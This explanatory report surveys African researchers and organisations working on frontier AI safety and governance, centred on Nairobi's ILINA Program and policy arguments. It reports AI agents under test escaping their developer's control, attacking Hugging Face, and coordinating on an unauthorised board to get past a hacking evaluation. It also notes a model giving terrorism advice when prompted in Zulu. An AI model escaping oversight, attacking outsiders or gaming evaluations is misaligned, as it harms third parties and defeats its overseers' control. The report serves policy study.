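# African researchers and organisations working on frontier AI safety and governance

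## Frontier AI safety and the African groups that work on it

Frontier AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and most of the people who study their dangers live outside Africa. A small community on the continent, together with Africans at universities abroad, also works on the subject. Its members teach courses, test models, write policy papers and sit on international bodies, though they do not all mean the same thing by "safety".

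Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is general-purpose because it can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A phone app that recognises diseased maize leaves is not frontier AI, however well it works, because it does only one job. The models that count as frontier change as the technology improves, and one from 2023 would be unremarkable today.

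Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems. For example, someone might use a model to help design a pathogen, or an AI system might act against its operators' wishes and they might be unable to stop it. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people by shutting down hospitals would be catastrophic but not existential.

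AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, but people differ on which harms it covers. Some mean mainly catastrophic risk from frontier models, while others include job losses, surveillance and election disinformation. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners most of whom work in Africa, includes ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as existential ones.

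Much of the field's technical work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might record how often a model breaks into a practice computer network, or give it a chance to cheat at a task and see whether it does. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that runs such tests on advanced models and studies their risks. Britain has had one since 2023, now called the AI Security Institute.

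Until July 2026, the worry about losing control of AI systems rested mostly on argument and laboratory demonstrations. That month, OpenAI was testing several models as agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. The agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review by METR, a research institute that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days. Earlier accounts had assumed one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised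 message board while trying to get past a common hacking evaluation. The incident was far from a catastrophe and is not evidence that an AI system could cause mass deaths, but it shows that agents under test at a leading company can escape and harm outsiders, which sceptics could previously dismiss as speculation.

### Bletchley and the Continental AI Strategy

Governments had taken up the subject almost three years earlier. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong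 responsibility for safety, including testing their systems through evaluations and other measures. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration was not legally binding, but the United States and China both accepted its warning of catastrophic risk.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states on the list. On the second day, a smaller group discussed how to test models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but no African state. China is also missing. African governments therefore had a small part in describing the danger and no part in discussing who would test for it.

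The summit led to AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, according to Segun and colleagues. No African country hosted one when they wrote in 2025. Of the states they had measurements for, 26.8% showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. In Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, published that May, Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo proposed a regional remedy in the form of a safety taskforce under the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had initiated the council, and a summit in Kigali had endorsed it only the month before.

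The main continental policy is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024. It is primarily a development plan, with fifteen action areas grouped under five focus areas: harnessing the benefits of AI, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. A section on safety and security covers cyberattacks, fraud, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. The strategy credits this list of threats to a British government paper. The Union planned a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an expert group on peace and security, and an annual safety conference. The strategy also recommends that the African Union Commission lead the continent's part in global debates about existential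 risk. The first phase runs from 2025 to 2026, a review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects begins in 2028. Member states have to turn it into national policy, and only six had a standalone AI strategy when the Union adopted the plan. Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that the frameworks governments were then drafting focused largely on growth, investment and competitiveness.

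*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines the same pattern more systematically. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and of the Union, and coded each by hand for its attention to development and to safety. Every strategy scored high on development. Attention to safety varied considerably and went overwhelmingly to near-term problems such as disinformation, data privacy and cybersecurity. They found little sustained discussion of the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems or of the concentration of power that might come with them. The sample is small, the coding rests on the two researchers' judgement, and speeches are a poor guide to what ministries do. Still, the findings on what governments choose to talk about fit the Union's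 own strategy well.

Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in explaining this as sensible triage by governments that are short of hospitals and electricity. They think the explanation is incomplete, partly because some of the harms have already arrived and partly because dependence on foreign technology grows while governments wait. The African safety community mostly agrees that waiting is a mistake, though its members disagree about which harms to start from.

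### Three strands

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, was an early source of money and people for work on catastrophic AI risk, in Africa as elsewhere. Effective Altruism UCT, the movement's student society at the University of Cape Town, describes an early event, held in 2023, on its web page *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*. The speakers included the society's chair, Zainab Chirwa, then a law student, and Jonas Kgomo, who had founded a grassroots lab to train young Africans in AI governance and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Another speaker, Benjamin Sturgeon, was an independent safety researcher who later presented for AI Safety Cape Town, a local community group.

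Groups with these roots start by asking what a highly capable AI model could do, who might misuse it, and what would happen if people lost control of it. They see Africa as a place that would suffer the consequences and that has talent to offer. AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, which trains people in Southern Africa for what it calls "AI risk preparedness", is a good example. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, which describes itself as a platform for Africans "to learn, conduct research and take action on AI safety", has a similar starting point.

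Research centres funded by development agencies usually start instead with harm to African societies. One is the hub at the University of Cape Town, which Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund through their Artificial Intelligence for Development programme, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) shows this outlook in its account of a webinar with Samuel Segun, the white paper's lead author. The organisers set aside "rogue algorithms, killer robots, or existential threats to humanity" and asked for whom safety is at stake.

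In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, digital policy researcher Liz Orembo separates model risk, the danger that comes from what a model can do, from deployment risk, the harm that arises from where and how people use it. A model's ability to help someone plan a biological attack is a model risk. An example of deployment risk is the automated grading systems that Chinasa Okolo described at a roundtable in February 2026, which had caused problems for students at African universities. Even a system that isn't powerful can do damage if the university trusts it and the student has no way to appeal. Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but objects that most international effort goes to them while many of the harms Africans experience come from deployment.

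She has a point about the tests, because an evaluation in a London laboratory can show whether a model will help with hacking, but not whether a registrar in another country will check the grades it produces. The distinction is less useful for deciding which risks African institutions can ignore. A pathogen can spread to countries that build no frontier models, and a weak health system makes an outbreak worse. The two kinds of risk also worsen each other. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a forum post of March 2026, an organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, argues that the slow loss of human oversight in places with weak regulators is one route to catastrophe. The post gives no worked-out example, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. If it is right, strengthening a regulator against today's harms also helps reduce catastrophic risk.

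Both camps took part in the February 2026 roundtable. A representative of AI Safety South Africa introduced a panel that included Jonathan Shock, who directs the UCT AI Initiative, and Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Thigo accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but he held that the real existential threats to Africa are the immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and human agency. These threats are not existential in the ordinary sense, since a country can recover from a stolen election. Thigo's claim was about priorities, and the other panellists kept returning to it.

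Other groups are volunteer-run or at an early stage, and their organisers mostly fit the work around other jobs. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, for example, sets out plans on its website for student-led hubs at universities and colleges across the country, and for bringing international training bootcamps to Nigeria so that participants need not travel abroad. It is too early to judge these plans by results. Groups of this kind draw on both of the outlooks above, and many of their events introduce AI to people who are new to the subject. One AI Safety Zambia meetup, which an organiser describes in *Building AI Safety Capacity in Zambia Through Community*, ended with ideas for workshops on prompting, verification and responsible use, which are closer to general AI literacy than to frontier risk.

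### Who belongs, and how many they are

This community includes people and groups that do sustained work on the risks of advanced or general-purpose AI and are African or based in Africa. Africans who do this work at institutions abroad therefore count, such as Sumaya Nur Adan at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A single meetup like the one in Zambia does not, though a group that kept going and moved on to those risks would. The criterion also excludes two much larger and better-known networks that Shock praised at the roundtable: Masakhane, which builds technology for African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba, which trains machine-learning researchers. Both add to the pool of people who could do safety work, but that is not their purpose.

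The number of people working on AI safety in Africa is uncertain. The Ibadan organiser wrote that they "can be counted on two hands", and that most lack dedicated support. This was an impression, and a reader challenged it in the comments by pointing to ILINA, the Cape Town hub and a new centre of Adan's. The organiser, who had not heard of Adan's centre, conceded that the field was "more alive than it appears from the outside". The white paper alone has 25 authors, but not all of them are African or work mainly on frontier risk, so that figure is not a reliable count either.

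Worldwide figures give only a sense of scale. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, another forum post, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. Its author searched for organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each, partly by guesswork. Commenters objected that this method misses people whose employers do not call themselves safety organisations. The two tables used for the estimate have 115 entries in total. None is recognisably based in Africa, although ILINA, AI Safety South Africa and the Cape Town hub could all arguably have been included.

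## The ILINA Program in Nairobi

ILINA stands for Initiative for Longtermism in Africa. Longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations, including people who may live thousands of years from now, should weigh heavily in decisions today. Longtermists tend to worry about anything that could end humanity early, and advanced AI is among their main concerns. The programme offers a seminar and a research fellowship to Africans at the start of their careers. It began with a broad longtermist focus and narrowed to AI within about three years.

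Cecil Abungu, a legal scholar, coordinates the ILINA Program. He took his first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's at Harvard. According to an older biography, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cecil Abungu*, he was lecturing at Strathmore and working on a doctorate at Cambridge while he coordinated ILINA, and his research included traditional African thought on the long-term future. The Institute for Law & AI's more recent biography, also titled *Cecil Abungu*, lists legal liability for highly capable AI in place of that topic.

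Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, backed Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The ILINA Program wrote in its call for the 2024 round that it had run a seminar and fellowship for the previous two years, which puts the start in 2022. This fits the numbering of the 2025 seminar, ILINA 4.0. For the 2024 round, the programme sought people interested in animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, especially from AI and biology. Fellows could work on AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare or pandemics.

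A year later, every question in the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the call for that year's fellows, concerned advanced AI. Pandemics remained only in a question about how to stop AI from leading to large biological attacks, and ILINA had dropped animal welfare. ILINA did not explain these changes in the call, but the shift in Abungu's research is probably part of the explanation.

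### The seminar and the fellowship

In 2024, undergraduates could apply for the seminar, either in person in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa. Recent graduates who wanted a research career could apply for the fellowship if they had a degree or would have one by that August, according to the One Health and Development Initiative's *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*. Fellows first attended the seminar, then worked on their own project for at least 20 hours a week from early September to late November, with a mentor and a stipend. That comes to roughly 240 hours, which is enough for a careful literature review or a small evaluation but not for fieldwork in several countries.

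By 2026 ILINA had split its fellowship, now called the Junior Research Fellowship, into a governance track for people with a social science or humanities background and a technical track for people with Python and quantitative skills. According to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, the weekly seminars run from April to June and the projects from August to November, which gives fellows up to a month longer for research than in 2024. The fellowship is remote, with occasional meetings in person. A notice on the listing states that its text is AI-generated, so the details may contain errors.

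ILINA's 2025 seminar had twelve weeks of classes between May and August, nine on AI safety governance and three on how to do research, according to Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*. It assumed very little technical knowledge. The first week covered what a computer is and how it works, and the second introduced machine learning. In the third week, participants considered whether frontier AI could lead to catastrophe and why that would matter morally, a question on which the rest of the course depends. Abungu also asked them to consider whether people overstate the danger, and his optional list included a discussion between Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype.

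The next two weeks covered companies' safety promises and how outsiders check them. The required reading on promises included an article about Google breaking its own, and the optional reading on evaluations included a paper on reasons to doubt that they do much good. Week six covered the burden of proof. Regulators usually need evidence of harm before they impose strict rules, but evidence of a catastrophe may arrive too late to be useful. One way around this is to require a safety case, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

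The last three governance classes covered control over computing power and training data, how much regulators should be able to know about companies' internal work, and who pays when AI causes harm. For the liability class, participants read about *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. The case was easy because the airline owned the website and the loss was a few hundred dollars. Deciding who should pay is much harder when a model has passed from a developer through several other companies before someone misuses it.

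The course is taught from Nairobi, but its reading is largely American and European. Abungu told participants that the classes would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. In the nine governance weeks, his own paper on the Global South and an article on unequal access to AI computing are optional. The focus on the US and EU is reasonable because the AI companies are mostly American and the EU wrote the most detailed law. But a participant who wanted to advise a Kenyan ministry would have had to work out alone how the material applied to Kenya.

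### What fellows study

The research agenda has moved further towards African problems than the syllabus had. The 2025 call contained six broad questions. For 2026, the ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas and describes a suitable project for each. The table roughly matches the 2025 questions to the 2026 areas. It omits two open-ended entries from 2025, one of which invited any other strong project on preventing catastrophic or existential risk.

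| 2025 question | Nearest area in 2026 |
|---|---|
| How existing law can help prevent catastrophic or existential risk | Legal doctrine and liability; AI agents; whistleblower protection |
| How to keep advanced AI from leading to large biological attacks | Misuse evaluations, which also cover manipulation, surveillance and healthcare |
| How to get governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk | African AI policymaking |
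| What levers those governments and their people have over AI development | EU AI law and Global South safety |
| No counterpart | Threat modelling for the Global South |

The third row shows the largest change. In 2025 ILINA wanted to know how to make governments worry about existential risk. In 2026 it wanted projects that turn evidence, including primary data on AI's effects in African countries, into recommendations for those governments. The 2026 document never uses the word "existential", though it still covers catastrophic risk in its sections on whistleblowers and on biological and chemical hazards. ILINA may have changed its mind, or it may have noticed that officials respond better to advice than to persuasion and that a fellow can finish a policy paper in four months.

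In the section on EU law, ILINA asks what a country with fewer regulators and different safety goals should change if it borrows from the EU's AI Act. Companies and governments outside Europe often adopt European rules because the European market is so large, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Another area is how the law of agency, contract and tort should apply to AI agents. ILINA chose this topic months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave lawyers a real case to consider.

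Whistleblower protection is the most legally technical of the seven. Most existing rules are designed for fraud or unsafe workplaces. An accountant who finds false invoices can point to the documents and the law that was broken, but an engineer at an AI company may have only a worrying test result, which colleagues interpret differently, about a harm that has never happened and that no regulation covers. Whistleblower laws often protect only people who had a "reasonable belief" in what they reported, or who reported a "foreseeable and material risk", and ILINA argues that neither phrase has a clear meaning in such a case.

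Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which is surely material. Yet by far the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so a judge could reasonably say the harm was not foreseeable. The probability is also a guess. If the law counts a belief as "reasonable" only when most experts share it, the engineer has no protection until the danger is widely accepted, when a warning is much less useful. If a respectable minority is enough, almost any fear about AI qualifies, because respectable researchers disagree about nearly every aspect of AI, and companies will object that staff can leak trade secrets at will.

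A law could avoid some of this by setting a low threshold for confidential reports to a regulator and a higher one for going to the press, but many countries lack a regulator able to understand such reports. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because a contractor in Nairobi who labels data for an American developer might have an employer in one country, a client in another and no claim to protection in either. ILINA wants applicants to pick one unresolved question of this kind, explain why existing research does not answer it, and show who would gain protection if it were resolved.

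Threat modelling means mapping the steps that could lead to a harm, so that someone can block one of them. ILINA requires that the pathway be specifically relevant to the Global South and that the harm be one that would not occur without frontier AI. Fellows work from the literature and interviews with experts.

A simple model might begin with a criminal gang that wants to extort a mobile-money company but has no skilled hackers. The gang gets hold of a capable AI agent, the agent finds a flaw in the company's systems, and millions of people who keep little cash can't buy food for several days. Each step is a place to intervene. The developer could make the agent refuse, the company could fix the flaw first, and the central bank could require a backup. The fellow also has to ask whether the gang could have cheaply hired a hacker instead. If so, the harm does not depend on frontier AI and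 the pathway fails ILINA's second condition.

That condition excludes many topics, such as automated grading at African universities, which needs no frontier model. It therefore separates ILINA from the development-funded centres, even though both now study African contexts. The first condition is also hard to apply. The May 2025 Brookings brief that Abungu co-wrote notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. An attacker in any country could use a translation tool to do the same, so weak safeguards in African languages endanger people everywhere, not only in Africa. African researchers are well placed to find these weaknesses.

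Expert interviews can show which of these pathways informed people find plausible and where a defence would be cheap, but not how likely any pathway is, because nobody has seen most of them happen.

### Published work

The homepage of *ilinaprogram.org* links to four publications, two from 2025 at Brookings and two at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The two Canadian pieces make the same argument about why countries in the Global South should care about highly capable AI. The longer one is a 2024 paper with Abungu as lead author. Fellows in the 2026 round have until November to finish their projects.

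Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, wrote *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* (2025) for Brookings. It is part of a series that Okolo introduced in *A new writing series* (2025) as a way to move past Western-centred approaches to AI safety. Chege asked whether shared models would let African researchers who cannot afford to build their own take part in safety work. She used "open access" to mean any kind of sharing, from paid use over the internet to models that anyone can download. She drew on published research, policy documents and an interview with Sienka Dounia, a technical alignment researcher at ILINA.

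She answered that sharing helps but is unreliable. Developers decide what to release and to whom, and Dounia told her that he meets scepticism when he requests access. Governments can also intervene. Her main example was a January 2025 American rule requiring licences to export the most advanced models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but a policy that one government can impose and drop within four months is still a fair illustration of dependence.

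Even free models need computing power. Chege cited a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions, in which 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. She pointed out that most AI funding in Africa goes to applications in health, farming and education. Her most promising suggestion was for African teams to specialise. Companies test their models mostly in English, so teams that can test them in other languages could offer to do so in exchange for access. She also proposed presenting safety research as protection for development projects, for instance by showing how misinformation from a model would undermine an education service. This might attract funding, but it would probably also steer the work towards the harms that development funders already care about.

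The essay makes an argument rather than reporting a study, and one interview with a colleague is thin evidence about how companies treat African researchers in general. It does show what ILINA's staff thought. At the launch event, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Chege defined AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow as the technology improves. She added that in Africa the work also means dealing with poverty, conflict and weak state institutions. A speaker from Oceania had just called the AI safety movement a "technological theology" that ignores present harms. Chege's definition focuses on frontier models but includes the harms they already cause.

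In the May brief, Abungu and his co-authors asked how Africa could get safety expertise quickly. They drew on published reports and collected no data. They argued that individual states would take too long, since recent recommendations for national AI governance have timelines of 12 or even 24 months and beyond. They therefore proposed a regional taskforce to check that the models in use meet safety standards. They wanted a working group of existing experts to come first, which could also represent the continent at meetings of the world's AI safety institutes. They suggested building on existing hubs and gave three examples, including ILINA. The suggestion is sensible, but it is not an independent endorsement of ILINA, because one of the authors runs the programme.

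### Where alumni go

In its 2024 call, ILINA wrote that alumni had gone on to the research fellowship at GovAI, a British centre for AI governance research, to the AI Futures Fellowship and to Animal Advocacy Africa's training programme. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a fundraising page on Manifund, makes the broader claim that the programme has "a creditable record" of helping Africans join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organisations. Neither page gives names or numbers. Tzu Kit Chan, a commenter on the fundraising page, supported the project out of trust in Abungu, which is evidence of Abungu's reputation but not of what the fellows went on to do.

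A note in Chege's essay lists Dounia as a former fellow of both ILINA and AI Futures who had become a research associate at ILINA. The note comes from a colleague, but it is specific enough to check. Abungu has also advised AI Futures, so a place there is weaker evidence of how outsiders rate ILINA's fellows than a place at GovAI would be.

Even a full list of where participants went next would not show how much ILINA had contributed. The programme tells donors that it selects people carefully, and carefully selected people often do well anyway. Knowing what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place would help.

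These claims are also in some tension with the Brookings brief, which calls for "sovereign" African expertise and less reliance on foreigners. Two of the three destinations in the 2024 call, GovAI and AI Futures, are outside programmes in a field whose main institutions are in Britain and the United States. If ILINA finds the most able young Africans and helps them leave, it could weaken the capacity Abungu wants to build.

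The case for going abroad is mostly professional. Someone learning to evaluate frontier models needs access to the models, computing power and colleagues who can spot mistakes, and Chege's essay explains why all of these are hard to get in Africa. A researcher who stays may end up doing something else. Those who leave can also keep contributing. Abungu has spent years at Cambridge while running a programme for Africans, and several people who wrote the white paper on African AI safety work at European universities. But anyone who left and lost touch would not appear in an African white paper, so these examples may make emigration look better than it is.

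Departures do the most harm in a community this small, where each one removes a noticeable share of the people. A regulator in Nairobi needs someone who knows the ministry and can come to a meeting at short notice. Credit also tends to go to institutions abroad. The white paper by Segun and colleagues and the Brookings brief both list Abungu under Cambridge, so a reader of either could easily miss that he runs a programme in Nairobi.

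African researchers can't always move abroad. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising page for a programme in Cape Town, refers to researchers who face restrictive visa requirements. The programme's organisers want to connect researchers in Cape Town with mentors abroad and to work with ILINA on responses to AI risk in Africa. ILINA's own fellowship is remote, so fellows can complete it without moving. Such programmes keep people on the continent while they train and form professional ties, but don't provide a job afterwards.

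A few months at GovAI probably builds African capacity if the fellow has a post to come back to, and ILINA has created at least two such posts, Chege's and Dounia's. A permanent move is harder to judge because its effect depends on whether the person keeps teaching or advising at home. ILINA could do much to resolve this by publishing where each year's fellows live and work two years later.

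## The argument that African states should prepare for highly capable AI

The main statement of this argument is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which Abungu wrote with Marie Victoire Iradukunda, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Aquila Hassan and Raqda Sayidali. The Centre for International Governance Innovation published it in December 2024. Iradukunda, the other lead author, is a former ILINA fellow, and Cass-Beggs runs the centre's initiative on global AI risks. They write about the whole Global South, which they put at more than 130 countries, but leave out China and Singapore. Their argument has five steps:

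1. Companies will probably build highly capable AI within five to ten years.
2. Its effects will reach countries that take no part in building it.
3. Countries in the Global South are more exposed to many of these effects and less able to absorb them.
4. Once the systems exist, governments there can do little on their own to keep the harm out.
5. Those governments can still influence how companies abroad develop the technology.

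Abungu and his co-authors conclude that governments should engage now, while companies are still developing the technology. All five steps of the argument are empirical claims, although the one about timing is a forecast. They rest on the hardly controversial moral premise that a government should try to protect its people from serious harm. Most of the dispute is about influence, which the co-authors assume more than they argue for.

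### What highly capable AI would be

In this argument, highly capable AI means systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They would also pursue long-term goals with little supervision, compare plans and adapt when circumstances changed. A chatbot can explain a clause in a shipping contract, but a highly capable system could negotiate the contract, book the ship and deal with customs when the cargo arrived late. The forecast that such systems will arrive between 2029 and 2034 comes from experts who expect models to keep improving as companies add computing power and data.

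The paper's definition of highly capable AI shifts. Early on, these systems outperform people at a variety of useful tasks, but in the discussion of economics they can do every cognitive task that a human can. The gloomiest economic predictions depend on the stronger definition, because a system that wrote software and answered customers but couldn't run a warehouse would eliminate jobs in Nairobi's call centres without leaving whole countries with nothing to sell. The weaker definition is enough to justify the worries about weapons and surveillance, and Abungu and his co-authors accept that existing systems could already cause milder versions of most of the harms they describe.

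AI has since gained some of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which frontier models beat PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. It also describes Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on its own. These findings don't show that AI can do most jobs, but they make the forecast harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. The concern has also spread beyond the safety groups. In March 2026, Lavina Ramkissoon, an ambassador representing the African Union, told a financial regulators' conference that Africa must not be caught off guard by AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence (Malinga, 2026, *Africa faces AI tipping point as superintelligence looms*).

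### How harm would reach countries that build nothing

Abungu and his co-authors start with Myanmar, where less than 1% of people had internet access in 2011 and about 44% had it by 2020. People used foreign social media platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. The example isn't about AI, but it illustrates how foreign software can spread faster than a country's institutions can adapt.

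Crime figures offer a more direct test. According to Mondaq's *Cybercrime Threats To Africa In 2026*, Interpol found that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa in 2025. Police in 36 countries answered Interpol's survey, and Interpol compared their answers with data from security and payments companies, but there is little reliable information about individual incidents. Reported losses were $484 million, or about 44 cents for every $1,000 of digital transactions. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true figure is probably higher, but most of the deepfake scams took small sums from individuals. Criminals are already using AI tools to harm people in countries that build no frontier models, though on a far smaller scale than the one that worries Abungu.

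Abungu and his co-authors argue that foreign backers could supply armed groups in poor countries with finished AI weapons, that smugglers could move them, and that fighters could adapt commercial products as prices fall. They make this argument in reply to the objection that such groups lack the skills and computing power to use advanced AI. They point to Sudan, where critics accuse Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of supplying drones and weapons to the warring sides. The argument is among the more convincing in the paper because it assumes only that new weapons would reach fighters by the same routes as old ones.

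AI could also harm African economies through trade, which is less obvious. A British company that now pays a call centre in Nairobi might replace it with AI software in Britain, and the workers would lose their jobs even if Kenya had banned AI. Better robots could later displace factory workers in the same way. A safety evaluation would not catch this harm, since the system would be doing what its owner wanted.

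The economic argument is also the most open to dispute. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) treats the effect on poorer countries as an open question that depends on what is holding each one back. A country short of doctors might gain a great deal from cheap medical advice, while one short of electricity might gain very little. South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) expects both transformative benefits and risks, and calls for regulation that promotes innovation as well as safeguards. Abungu and his co-authors also describe Global South economies as dependent on labour-intensive manufacturing for export, which fits Vietnam or Bangladesh better than the many African countries that mostly sell minerals, oil and crops. In those countries, AI threatens the prospect of escaping poverty through manufacturing more than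 it threatens existing income.

### Whether the harm would be worse there

If AI makes fighting cheaper or deadlier, places with many wars will suffer more. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe already face allegations of using AI to monitor journalists, politicians and activists, and more capable systems would make such surveillance cheaper. They could also remove a traditional check on dictators, which is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, by replacing those soldiers with machines that obey their owners.

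However, Abungu and his co-authors overstate what the history of repression shows. They call it "infinitely likely" that rulers will feel emboldened by what earlier ones did, yet the same section describes a wave of democratisation since the 1970s. A country's past dictatorships may be a reason to worry about its next government, but many countries with such a past are no longer dictatorships.

Their case on manipulation is weaker. They argue that AI systems could deceive people in the Global South more easily because people there trust AI more and have less education. One of their main sources is a survey which found that people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do. But their definition of the Global South excludes China, and South Africa is the only African country of the four. Research does link education to resisting false scientific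 claims, but they can only suggest that education may also help people resist a persuasive AI system that has a lot of information about them.

Abungu and his co-authors also worry about cultural bias. Developers train models mainly on data in which Western societies are over-represented, then adjust them using human judgements that carry their own biases. Abungu and his co-authors doubt that retraining on local data would fix this, because the earlier training would still shape what the model treats as right or wrong. Researchers have measured such biases in existing models. The biases are harmful but not catastrophic, so their inclusion shows that the paper's idea of danger is broader than mass death.

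The last danger is that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, with results that could include human extinction. Africa's greater vulnerability hardly matters here, because extinction would leave no country better off than another. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, later concluded that Africa is unlikely to produce its own distinct forms of this problem and more likely to expose faults that models have everywhere, because African conditions differ from those in training. For instance, an AI agent tested on complete digital records might behave strangely in a hospital where half the files are on paper and the power fails every afternoon.

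The claim that poorer countries are less able to cope rests partly on the limited capacity of their regulators. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) covered a survey that included 130 central banks and financial authorities. Only 24% collected data on how the industry used AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the launch that authorities in emerging markets often lack the data and skills to adopt AI themselves. His remark supports the claim, but the survey covered rich and poor countries together, so it mainly shows that financial supervisors are behind almost everywhere.

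### What the paper asks governments to do

A government could try to block access to a dangerous model, but users could get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from. Even China's internet controls are imperfect. The government could also try to restrict the computing that runs the model, but it might not know which data centre to target, and the centre might be in another country. Abungu and his co-authors add that, as far as they knew, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society.

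These points are good reasons to doubt that a country can keep AI out, but they don't show that it is helpless. Even without control over the model itself, a central bank can require payment backups, as in the mobile-money example, and a health ministry can refuse to buy software that nobody has tested in local clinics.

The paper recommends that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, since advice on AI in general tends to be about current products. It also recommends that they cover the risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider effects in the Global South. Researchers and civil society groups could also apply pressure, including through their counterparts in the West.

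These requests are in some tension with the preceding account of weak states, since a government that cannot investigate an app in its own capital seems unlikely to change a company's plans in California. But joining a coalition takes much less capacity than enforcing a law. A small country can send a well-briefed diplomat to a negotiation even if it has no laboratory and few inspectors.

### The proposed regional taskforce

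The permanent regional taskforce that Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo proposed in their Brookings brief could do some of this work. They suggested convening a working group first, partly to gain access to information about risks that the world's AI safety institutes share with each other but would not otherwise volunteer.

The taskforce would then study how AI risks appear in particular African countries, which governments need to know before they can write sensible rules. It would also help countries set up their own safety units. As these units matured, the taskforce would become a forum for comparing methods, and each unit would run its own tests. At least on paper, this arrangement answers the worry that a regional body would take over from national governments.

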